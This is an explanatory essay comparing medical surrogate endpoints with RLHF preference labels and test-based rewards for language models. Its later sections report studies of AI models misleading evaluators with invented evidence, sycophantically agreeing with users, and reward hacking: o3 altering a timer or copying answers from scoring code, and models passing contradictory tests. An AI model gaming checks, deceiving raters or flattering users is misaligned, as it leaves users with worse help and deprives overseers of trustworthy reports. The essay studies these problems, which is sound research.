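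Regulatory guidelines also keep the old scores in use. In *Expert Delphi Consensus on Surrogate Endpoints for Treatment Assessment* (2025), 23 specialists judged the two biopsy goals appropriate for deciding whether to approve and pay for drugs, mostly because current guidelines call for these goals. For everyday care, they preferred tests that don't require a biopsy.

### Liver stiffness

The leading alternative to a biopsy is measuring the liver's stiffness, since scar tissue is stiffer than healthy tissue. A scanner sends a small vibration through the skin and uses ultrasound to measure how fast it travels. Fierce Biotech's *FDA considers noninvasive liver endpoint for clinical trials* points out that a biopsy can miss the worst areas, because it takes only a tiny piece of the liver and the disease is unevenly spread.

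On August 27, 2025, the FDA (2025) announced that it had accepted a proposal to qualify liver stiffness as a "reasonably likely" surrogate endpoint. Liver stiffness would stand in for death or a serious liver problem in adults with MASH and moderate to advanced liver scarring but no cirrhosis. Echosens, which makes scanners that measure liver stiffness, submitted the proposal with letters of support from Eli Lilly, Boehringer Ingelheim and Novo Nordisk.

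Accepting the proposal is the first of three steps and does not let companies use the measure to win approval. Next, Echosens and the FDA must agree on a plan for the data Echosens must supply. In November 2026, biopsy was still the regulatory standard for approving MASH drugs, according to an interview with the liver specialist Rohit Loomba (2026), *MASH Follow-Up Gaps Start With Low Recognition*.

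The evidence that liver stiffness predicts illness is good. AASLD's *Noninvasive Liver Test Performs as Well as Biopsy in Predicting Liver Outcomes* describes a study of 3,532 patients in which stiffness and biopsy were about equally accurate at predicting liver failure, transplants and deaths from liver disease. Laurent Castera, one of the researchers, said this showed that stiffness could be a viable alternative endpoint in trials. The result is a reason to consider stiffness, but it doesn't show whether stiffness or biopsy results respond to a drug as the outcomes do.

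A literature review by the Forum for Collaborative Research shows the gap. Its prognosis studies covered 27,684 patients, of whom 1,360 (4.9%) had a liver-related event. Its treatment studies covered 6,295 patients and measured changes in liver stiffness. To link changes in stiffness to later events, researchers need trials that record both, preferably for several drugs.

The 23 specialists agreed that a fall in stiffness of at least 30%, for example from 12 to 8.4 kilopascals, is reasonably likely to mean a better long-term outcome. Their opinion is informed, but specialists in the 1980s also had good reasons to think, wrongly, that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives.

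### Walking speed in Duchenne muscular dystrophy

European regulators have already accepted a new measure from a wearable device for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare genetic disease that weakens children's muscles until they can no longer walk. Trials usually measure how far a child can walk in six minutes at a clinic, which depends on the child's mood and energy that day. The new measure, the *stride velocity 95th centile*, is the speed that only the fastest 5% of the child's strides exceed. It comes from sensors that the child wears at home, at least one of them at the ankle.

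*Unleashing the full potential of digital outcome measures in clinical trials* (Tackney, Carpenter and Villar, 2024) describes how the developers of the new measure tested it. When children walked for six minutes, the device's estimate of the distance differed from physiotherapists' measurements by 0.75 meters on average. Two 15-day recordings of the same child agreed closely (0.94, where 1 is perfect). The typical speed was 1.58 meters per second for children with the disease and 2.71 for healthy children of the same age. The paper also cites an estimate that, to show that a drug had stabilized the disease, a trial would need 30 patients per group with the new measure, compared with 100 with the six-minute test.

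The European Medicines Agency accepted the measure as a secondary endpoint in 2019 and as a primary endpoint, the main measure of a trial's success, in July 2023. Its *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint* (2023) gives the measure's relationship with the six-minute test as the main reason. The agency calls the two "highly correlated", although the correlations it reports between the measure and established tests are only 0.63 to 0.68.

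Those correlations compare children with one another. The agency found that *changes* in the new measure correlated poorly with changes in the old tests, which is more worrying for a trial. The developers replied that the old tests are not sensitive enough to detect short-term changes. The agency accepted this only in part, because the old tests did detect a decline over 12 months, and by then changes in the new measure should have correlated better with changes in the old tests. The agency suggested that longer follow-up might help.

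Evidence about treatment was limited. Eleven children had started taking corticosteroids, and their speed rose significantly at three and six months but not at nine or twelve, with no untreated group for comparison. The agency also rejected the developers' claim that a change of 0.1 to 0.2 meters per second would matter to patients. In one small comparison, children whose condition had worsened had lost only 0.07 meters per second more than children who were stable. Patients and caregivers seemed to care more about climbing stairs, getting in and out of chairs or bed, and fatigue than about top speed.

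The agency therefore lets a trial use stride speed as its primary endpoint, but the trial succeeds only if established tests also show a consistent benefit. The same condition already applies to the six-minute test.

Unlike a liver score, walking speed is worth improving even if it doesn't predict a distant outcome, because patients value walking itself. But the case still shows how much a new measure can depend on the old one. Agreement with the six-minute test helped the new measure win acceptance, but its greater sensitivity, the main reason to prefer it, made the two disagree about change. Following children until they lose the ability to walk would be a better way to decide which measure to believe. The developers told the agency they planned to study how well stride speed predicts such milestones.

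### The FDA's advice on digital measures

The FDA's *Key Considerations for the Development and Use of Digitally Derived Measures* (2026), published in August, divides the evidence for measures like this into three parts. Its example is how long patients with heart disease walk without stopping:

| Part | Question in the example |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does the sensor measure acceleration accurately? |
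| Analytical validation | Does the software count steps correctly in these patients? |
| Clinical validation | Does the length of a walk reflect the patients' health and change when their health changes? |

The required evidence depends on how a trial uses the measure. For a primary endpoint in a trial meant to support approval, the FDA expects developers to set performance thresholds in advance and test the measure on new data from the intended patients. For an exploratory endpoint, older data may be enough. If an update to an AI algorithm during a trial might affect the results, developers may need to validate the measure again.

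At a public meeting on August 27, 2026, the FDA statistician Cynthia Fisher said that companies often test their algorithms on healthy volunteers and assume that they will also work in sick people (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*). FDA officials at the meeting also said that companies confuse clearance to sell a device with proof that its measurements make a good endpoint. Clearance shows that a device measures something accurately under stated conditions, but not that the measurement can support a conclusion about a drug.

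Missing data can hide a drug's effect completely. Fisher noted that some patients take off their devices on their worst days. Suppose a patient walks for 20 minutes on a good day and 5 minutes on a bad one, and has three bad days in ten. The true average is 15.5 minutes. A drug that reduces the bad days to one in ten raises the average to 18.5. But if the patient never wears the device on bad days, the recorded average is 20 minutes both before and after treatment. Fisher advised companies to find out whose data is missing, when and why, instead of only reporting how much.

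When a measure captures something new, there may be no older measure to compare it with. The FDA advises developers to discuss with its reviewers how to justify the measure, which is sensible but leaves them without a clear standard.

### Approving drugs on a "reasonably likely" surrogate

Under its *accelerated approval* program, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in another trial. Semaglutide became the second approved drug for MASH through this program on August 15, 2025, based on biopsies after 72 weeks (HCPLive, 2025).

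Supporters argue that patients with a fatal or disabling disease can't wait for certainty. If a drug works, people outside the trial go without it for every year spent counting deaths. Shorter trials also make it affordable to test more drugs. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab is a favorable example. The FDA approved it in January 2023 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and gave it full approval six months later after a trial found that it modestly slowed patients' decline.

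Critics reply that confirmation can come very late or not at all. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 because fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. A larger trial, published in 2019, found no reduction in premature births and no benefit to babies. The FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023, so women took an apparently useless drug for 12 years. Once a drug is on sale, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. And a drug can improve its surrogate while harming patients, as CAST showed.

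The agenda for an FDA workshop (2023) listed talks on both amyloid and Makena. Neither case shows how often accelerated approval turns out well. The argument for accelerated approval is strongest for diseases with no good treatment, when the confirmatory trial is already under way and will finish soon. It is much weaker for a disease that patients can live with for years, because they lose less by waiting and a hidden harm has more time to accumulate.

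People on both sides object that the FDA's reasoning is hard to follow. Citeline's *'No Simple Formula'* reports that an FDA official told a National Academies meeting that the agency has no simple formula for "reasonably likely", and that some panelists asked it to be more open about its decisions. Companies also want more predictability, and the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Preliminary Policy Roadmap Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) records their requests for clearer communication and public examples.

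Besides testing a drug, each confirmatory trial adds a data point to the comparison between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome. This evidence is mostly missing for both old and new scores. Companies could collect it for several measures at once by recording liver stiffness and AI scores in trials that already use biopsies. But they usually abandon a drug that fails on the accepted surrogate, so researchers seldom find out whether it would have helped patients anyway.

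## Rater preferences as training labels for language models

Chatbot developers seldom learn whether an answer helped the person who asked, but they can show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to write answers that people would choose. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A chatbot can win its raters' approval without giving better answers, just as a drug can improve a biopsy score without helping the patient.

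### From a rater's choice to a trained chatbot

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a rater's choice between them. Developers use these examples to train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. To connect scores with choices, they usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952:

P(raters choose A over B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

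If two answers have equal scores, raters choose each one half the time. If a share p of raters choose answer A over answer B, A's score minus B's is ln(p / (1 − p)). Developers adjust the network until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one, and 60% choose the wrong one. The reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favor of the wrong answer, which exactly reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. But developers then train the chatbot to get high scores, and a chatbot that always picks the higher-scoring answer gives the wrong one every time.

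In practice, developers also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

β is the strength of the optimization, and a weaker penalty means a higher β. With a score gap of 0.41, each one-unit increase in β multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. The table shows how often the chatbot gives the wrong answer after optimization.

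| Strength of optimization (β) | Wrong 50% of the time at first | Wrong 10% of the time at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The raters' bias is the same in every row. A model that copies a radiologist's grades is about as biased as the radiologist, but a chatbot that maximizes a score can become far more biased than its raters.

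Maximizing a score removes random error even more thoroughly than Goldberg's formulas did, although it enlarges any bias that most raters share. Suppose that 90% of attentive raters choose the correct answer, but 40% of all raters click at random. Raters then choose the correct answer 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. The random clicks shrink the gap between the two answers' scores from 2.20 to 1.05, but a chatbot that maximizes the score still always gives the correct answer because its score is higher.

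Real chatbots can choose among many answers, not just two. If the chatbot can also write a clear correct answer that raters prefer to the confident wrong one 70% of the time, that answer gets the highest score, and strong optimization will favor it. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behavior becomes more common exactly when the original model's answers that show it have a higher average e^(β × score) than its other answers, where β is the strength of optimization. Under weak optimization, this means that answers showing the behavior have a higher average score. Under strong optimization, a few answers with very high scores can determine whether the behavior becomes more common.

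### How preferences differ from clinical scores

A pathologist's fibrosis score and a rater's preference are both human judgments, but the pathologist uses written criteria, and researchers have tracked patients for years to see how the scores relate to illness and death. A preference rater usually answers a general question about which reply is better, and nobody checks what happened to the person who followed the advice. The rater's single choice also combines accuracy, tone, length and layout, whereas a pathologist's form would list the features of the tissue separately.

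The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth the way answers to mathematics problems are. Raters work under time pressure and may reward wrong answers that sound confident.

Raters also disagree often. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that when two reviewers compared the same pair of conference papers, they favored the same one 61% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so their kappa was about 0.22, lower than the 0.33 to 0.46 for pathologists scoring liver inflammation. Finance experts who compared pairs of AI answers for *AgenticFinBench* (2026) agreed somewhat more often, on 71% of pairs with ties allowed. This disagreement matters less than the lack of a link between ratings and outcomes, because without that link a developer can't tell whether the majority is right.

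### Higher scores for worse results

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used video games to test what happens when a system optimizes a learned reward (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). They trained programs to play nine games using choices between clips less than two seconds long. In most runs, a simulated rater chose clips according to the game's points, so the labels were correct.

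The researchers then froze the trained reward models and used them to train new players from scratch. In three games, the reward model's scores rose sharply while the real points collapsed, because the players had found behavior that the reward model overrated. When the researchers kept collecting new comparisons during training, the problem did not persist, because the rater saw the bad behavior and marked it down.

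New comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts its raters' preferences, but not the raters' own mistakes, such as approving an argument that sounds right but isn't.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this second problem. They trained chatbots to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers already knew which answers were correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after training.

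| Task and source of the reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The chatbots' accuracy barely changed after training, but they supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the chatbots misled evaluators much less often.

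Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious flaws in the passage experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. Because the chatbot couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could reward little except a persuasive style.

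The three researchers repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, a newer language model, the full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

The original team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, that real raters don't have time to check a long document either. That reasonably justifies hiding the passage from the reward model, but not hiding most of it from the chatbot. Neither team tested a chatbot that could read the whole passage against a judge that could not, which is the case that matters most for advanced AI.

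The results from 2024 are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They do fit the narrower claim that training on approval rewards persuasion when the judge can't check the answer. When the full passages were available, the same kind of training made the chatbot more accurate.

### What raters reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for patterns in seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a small network to find features that differ between paired answers, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length. The table gives some of these estimates in percentage points.

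| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

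Visitors to LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred responses that refused to help with violence or crime. A developer who combines the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory labels.

Some patterns are probably shortcuts. In another dataset, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject where it is relevant.

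The study left out questions with objectively correct answers, so it can't show how often raters choose false answers. It also measures associations rather than causes, though a reward model can learn either.

Reward models may also exaggerate the preferences in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add structure while changing little else, and the reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time.

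These two figures describe different sets of answers, so comparing them overstates the exaggeration. On the rewritten answers, reward models and the majority of three human judges disagreed in only about 15% of cases involving structure. The evidence is stronger for jargon and vagueness, where reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of cases, usually because they gave the higher score to the answer with more jargon or vaguer claims. In the training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when the other had none, so a small imbalance in the labels may have been enough to produce this bias in the reward models.

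Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse version was marked as rejected. Across all the features they studied, this reduced the models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the early research. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models tended to be more sycophantic. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and showed that people's recorded preferences favored answers that matched the user's views.

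Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

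The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the kept answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model gave agreement the higher score, and less sycophantic on the others. So preference training can teach a chatbot to correct its users, provided the reward model scores the correction higher.

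Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on LMArena, but they have not tested this.

Replacing human raters with AI doesn't necessarily help. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many teams new to this kind of training now skip human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had three commercial language models compare answers, they chose the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

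#### Higher ratings and fewer apologies

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of a chatbot with its effect on them. They first found that 11 chatbots, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The chatbots sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Newer models may behave differently.

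In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse their actions or to question them. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. In this and two other experiments, people rated the agreeable answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were 13% more likely to say they would use the agreeable chatbot again.

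These ratings are a bad surrogate for how well a chatbot helps people repair their relationships, because a chatbot that agrees with people gets higher ratings but makes them less likely to repair those relationships. A developer who trained on the ratings would make the chatbot worse at helping people do so.

The researchers measured only what people intended to do just after the chat, not whether they apologized or the relationship recovered. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people may have had nothing to apologize for. The other two experiments avoid that problem by using imagined conflicts in which the Reddit community had blamed the person whose role the participant took. In those experiments, agreement reduced willingness to make amends by 21% and 28%.

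### Expert raters and ordinary raters

An obvious remedy is to ask people who know more. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to medical questions. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots similarly well. These groups are very small, but *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found something similar. Its participants rated even inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

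Laypeople may disagree with experts because they want something different, not because they have missed what experts see. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India in which people chose between two fictional medical chatbots, Verity, which declined to prescribe medication, and Max, which was willing to. Among people with more education, 64% chose Verity, compared with only 28% of those with less. Some participants wanted antibiotics even when they accepted that the illness might not call for them.

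If the two groups were the same size, Max would win 54% of the choices overall. The reward model would learn a gap of ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16, and a chatbot that maximized the score would offer the medication to everyone, including the people who preferred Verity.

Reward models trained on general preferences can also perform close to chance on specialized judgments. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* tested leading public reward models on pairs that scientists had rated. The best matched the scientists' ratings 53% of the time on feasibility, 55% on probability and 49% on novelty, where guessing would give about 50%. On average, models trained on the scientists' own preferences did 14 percentage points better than the strongest alternatives.

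That is a large improvement, but only in agreement with opinions. The pathologists who rated Hodgkin's disease were experts too, and their severity ratings had almost no relationship with survival. Experts can also prefer the same answers as laypeople. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated AI answers above answers written by therapists, finding them clearer, more encouraging and more respectful. The comparison did not measure whether the answers improved anyone's mental health.

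### When the preference is what developers want to measure

Defenders of preference training have a good reply to much of this criticism. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. If a reader finds one explanation clearer than another, no laboratory test can show that the reader is wrong about how clear it seemed. In such cases, the person's judgment is part of what developers are trying to measure. Replacing it with an expert's score or a later outcome would measure something else, just as replacing a patient's pain report with a knee grade does.

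This reply supports using each person's own preference, but not necessarily the average of everyone's. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in one dataset preferred paragraphs to lists, although most preferred lists. The 18% were not making an error, but a single reward model that favors lists would give them the format they like less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries, as a better approach because it treats differences between people as something to study instead of noise.

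The reply fails when the choice depends on a fact the rater has not checked. One useful test is whether the rater would change the choice after learning more. A rater who preferred a medical answer because it sounded certain would probably reject it on learning that the dose was wrong, but one who likes a poem will probably still like it after reading a critic's objections.

"Helpful" can mean that an answer felt helpful or that its advice will work, and a user can't yet judge whether the advice will work. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people could judge correctly that they liked the agreeable chatbot and still be wrong about whether it had given them good advice.

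A rater's preference also doesn't establish what is in other people's interests. The LMArena visitors who voted against refusals may have truly preferred the unsafe answers, but those answers could harm someone else. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such examples and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no clear loss in its other abilities. The researchers reversed the labels because they decided that the visitors' wishes were the wrong target for these requests, not because they had a better measurement of what the visitors wanted.

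Developers can use preferences as labels only for questions that preferences settle. They need a different label for whether an answer is true or a program runs. In another experiment, Movva and colleagues adjusted a reward model to individual annotators' taste for paragraphs or lists, but not to their political or moral preferences. With 16 conversations per person, the model's predictions improved by up to 1.1%.

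## Training on results instead of ratings

When a chatbot writes a program, developers can run the code instead of asking a rater whether it looks right. Many developers now train models with this kind of check, rewarding a model when its program passes a set of tests, its answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, or a computer accepts its proof. A persuasive style doesn't help a model pass these checks, but a model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem.

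### The argument for rewards from the world

David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the *agent*) tries actions, receives a number called a *reward*, and learns to act in ways that raise it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human ratings are the wrong reward for an agent meant to surpass people:

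1. An expert who rates an action, such as a health assistant's advice, does so before anyone has followed the advice.
2. The rating therefore records what the expert expects to happen.
3. If a strategy works better than experts expect, an agent that tries it gets a low reward and learns to avoid it.
4. An agent can learn such strategies only if its reward comes from the consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a language student's exam result.

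Silver and Sutton call rewards of this kind *grounded*. People can still supply them. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it tasted good is reporting a consequence, while an expert who reads the recipe is predicting one. A patient's pain report differs from a radiologist's grade in a similar way.

Suppose an agent can play a game in two styles. Style A looks sound and wins 50% of the time, while style B looks reckless and wins 70%. If 80% of raters prefer A, collecting more ratings will only confirm that preference. An agent that plays 1,000 games in each style will win about 500 and 700, a gap too large to be luck. With only 20 games in each, though, A would do at least as well as B about one time in eight. Learning from results takes many attempts, which are easy to make in a game but very hard to make in medicine.

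According to Silver and Sutton, ratings usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, but an agent can still become better than its raters. Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than most of the psychologists they copied, and a Go player can recognize a brilliant move without being able to find it. The limit is what raters can recognize as good, and an agent can improve a lot before it reaches that limit.

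### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest evidence for the argument comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround more territory with their stones. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had started by learning to predict moves in human games. DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone. The company's reason was that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

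AlphaGo Zero uses a network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability p and predicts the winner with a number v between −1 and 1. Before every move, a search explores about 1,600 continuations and produces better move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

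(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first part brings the predicted winner closer to the actual one. The rest brings the network's immediate choice of move closer to what the search found. No human move appears anywhere in the formula.

For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained another network of the same design to predict moves in human games from an internet Go server. They tested both networks on professional games:

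| | Trained on human games | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner (guessing gives 0.25) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The self-taught network predicted game winners more accurately than the human-trained network, though it was worse at predicting professionals' moves. It beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A developer who ranked the two networks by their agreement with experts would have kept the weaker player.

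The networks were also trained on different amounts of data. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in those three days, far more than the human archive contained, so the kind of label may not explain the whole gap. But the extra games are themselves an advantage of training on results, since a program that learns from results can make its own training data.

Go suits the argument unusually well because the measured result, winning, is the goal itself. The rules decide every game exactly, the program can't change them, and a lost game harms no one. Health costs matched patients' need for care much less closely.

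Even in Go, a program trained on a correct reward can have weaknesses. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a self-taught program that plays far better than any human. Their opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by capturing a large circular group of KataGo's stones, and a strong amateur later learned to beat KataGo the same way. The games KataGo had played against itself apparently included too few positions of this kind.

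### Answers, tests and proofs

Language models can learn from results wherever a computer can check their work. In the method behind the R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program marks each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score called its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

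Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

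A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from results, and training on human data usually makes that possible. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using a *proof checker*, a program that verifies every step. So a system trained on results may still depend heavily on human work, even when people supply only a thousandth of its examples.

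By late 2026, AI had achieved in mathematics much of what Silver and Sutton predicted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with computer-checkable answers. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. No rater could have shown a model how to prove it, because nobody knew how. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that the proof was one of two developments that alarmed many people in the AI industry.

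It's unclear from these successes how much of the improvement came from training on checkable results, since the companies also used more human text, larger models and longer computation. Still, one would expect such training to work best in mathematics, because a proof checker tests every step, so an argument that merely sounds right will fail.

A proof checker doesn't test whether a proof is useful to a reader. The first computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million lines. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. The checker accepts both versions, although a mathematician would much rather read the short one. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as mathematicians understand it, because the checker would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement.

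Other checks cover less, since a model can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning or a lucky guess, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

### Passing the test without doing the task

*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way that the developers did not intend. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in about 30% of attempts by OpenAI's model o3 on one set of research engineering problems. In some attempts, o3 altered the clock that timed its program or copied the correct answer from the scoring software. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR attributed the difference to o3 being able to read the whole scoring program in the first set. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behavior was what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so it was not simply confused about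 the task.

It is usually hard to tell whether a passing program cheated. To make cheating detectable, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini created ImpossibleBench in 2025. They changed a benchmark's tests to contradict the written instructions, so a program can pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. Hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the models worse at ordinary problems, where seeing a failed test helps them find mistakes.

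These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may cheat less. But the incentive doesn't depend on the model, and tests that are a good reward for easy problems can be a terrible one for hard problems. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds a way to trick the tests. If half of all attempts solve the problem properly, only 0.2% of the passing attempts are tricks. If the problem is so hard that only one attempt in 10,000 solves it, tricks make up 91% of the passing attempts, and training mostly rewards cheating.

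Even without any trick, a program can pass its tests and still fall short. In 2025, METR had an AI agent attempt 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but METR judged that none of its solutions was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. In 2026, METR asked maintainers of such projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The tests checked whether the code worked on certain inputs, but the maintainers also wanted code that other people could read and change.

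### Can user feedback repair the reward?

One measurement rarely captures everything a person wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward model that combines many measurements according to the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the developers use this feedback to adjust the combination. Silver and Sutton think a small amount of feedback could correct a badly chosen reward while the agent does most of its learning from the measurements.

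Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that this plan doesn't solve the problem. An agent can satisfy any reward of this kind in ways nobody wanted, and it isn't clear that adding human feedback helps. A fitness agent could raise the step count by persuading the user to shake the tracker. If the user's satisfaction also counts, the agent could raise that by flattering or deceiving the user. Byrnes is mainly worried about agents much more capable than today's, which might foresee that a complaint would change their reward and hide what the user would complain about.

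Silver and Sutton's proposal improves on ordinary preference training in one way. A user who has followed a fitness plan for three months knows more about it than a rater who has only read it. But they describe user feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements as a means to it. The agent therefore still depends on human judgment, and the user can't feel every consequence. A plan that makes someone feel energetic while slowly damaging their joints would get good feedback for quite a while.

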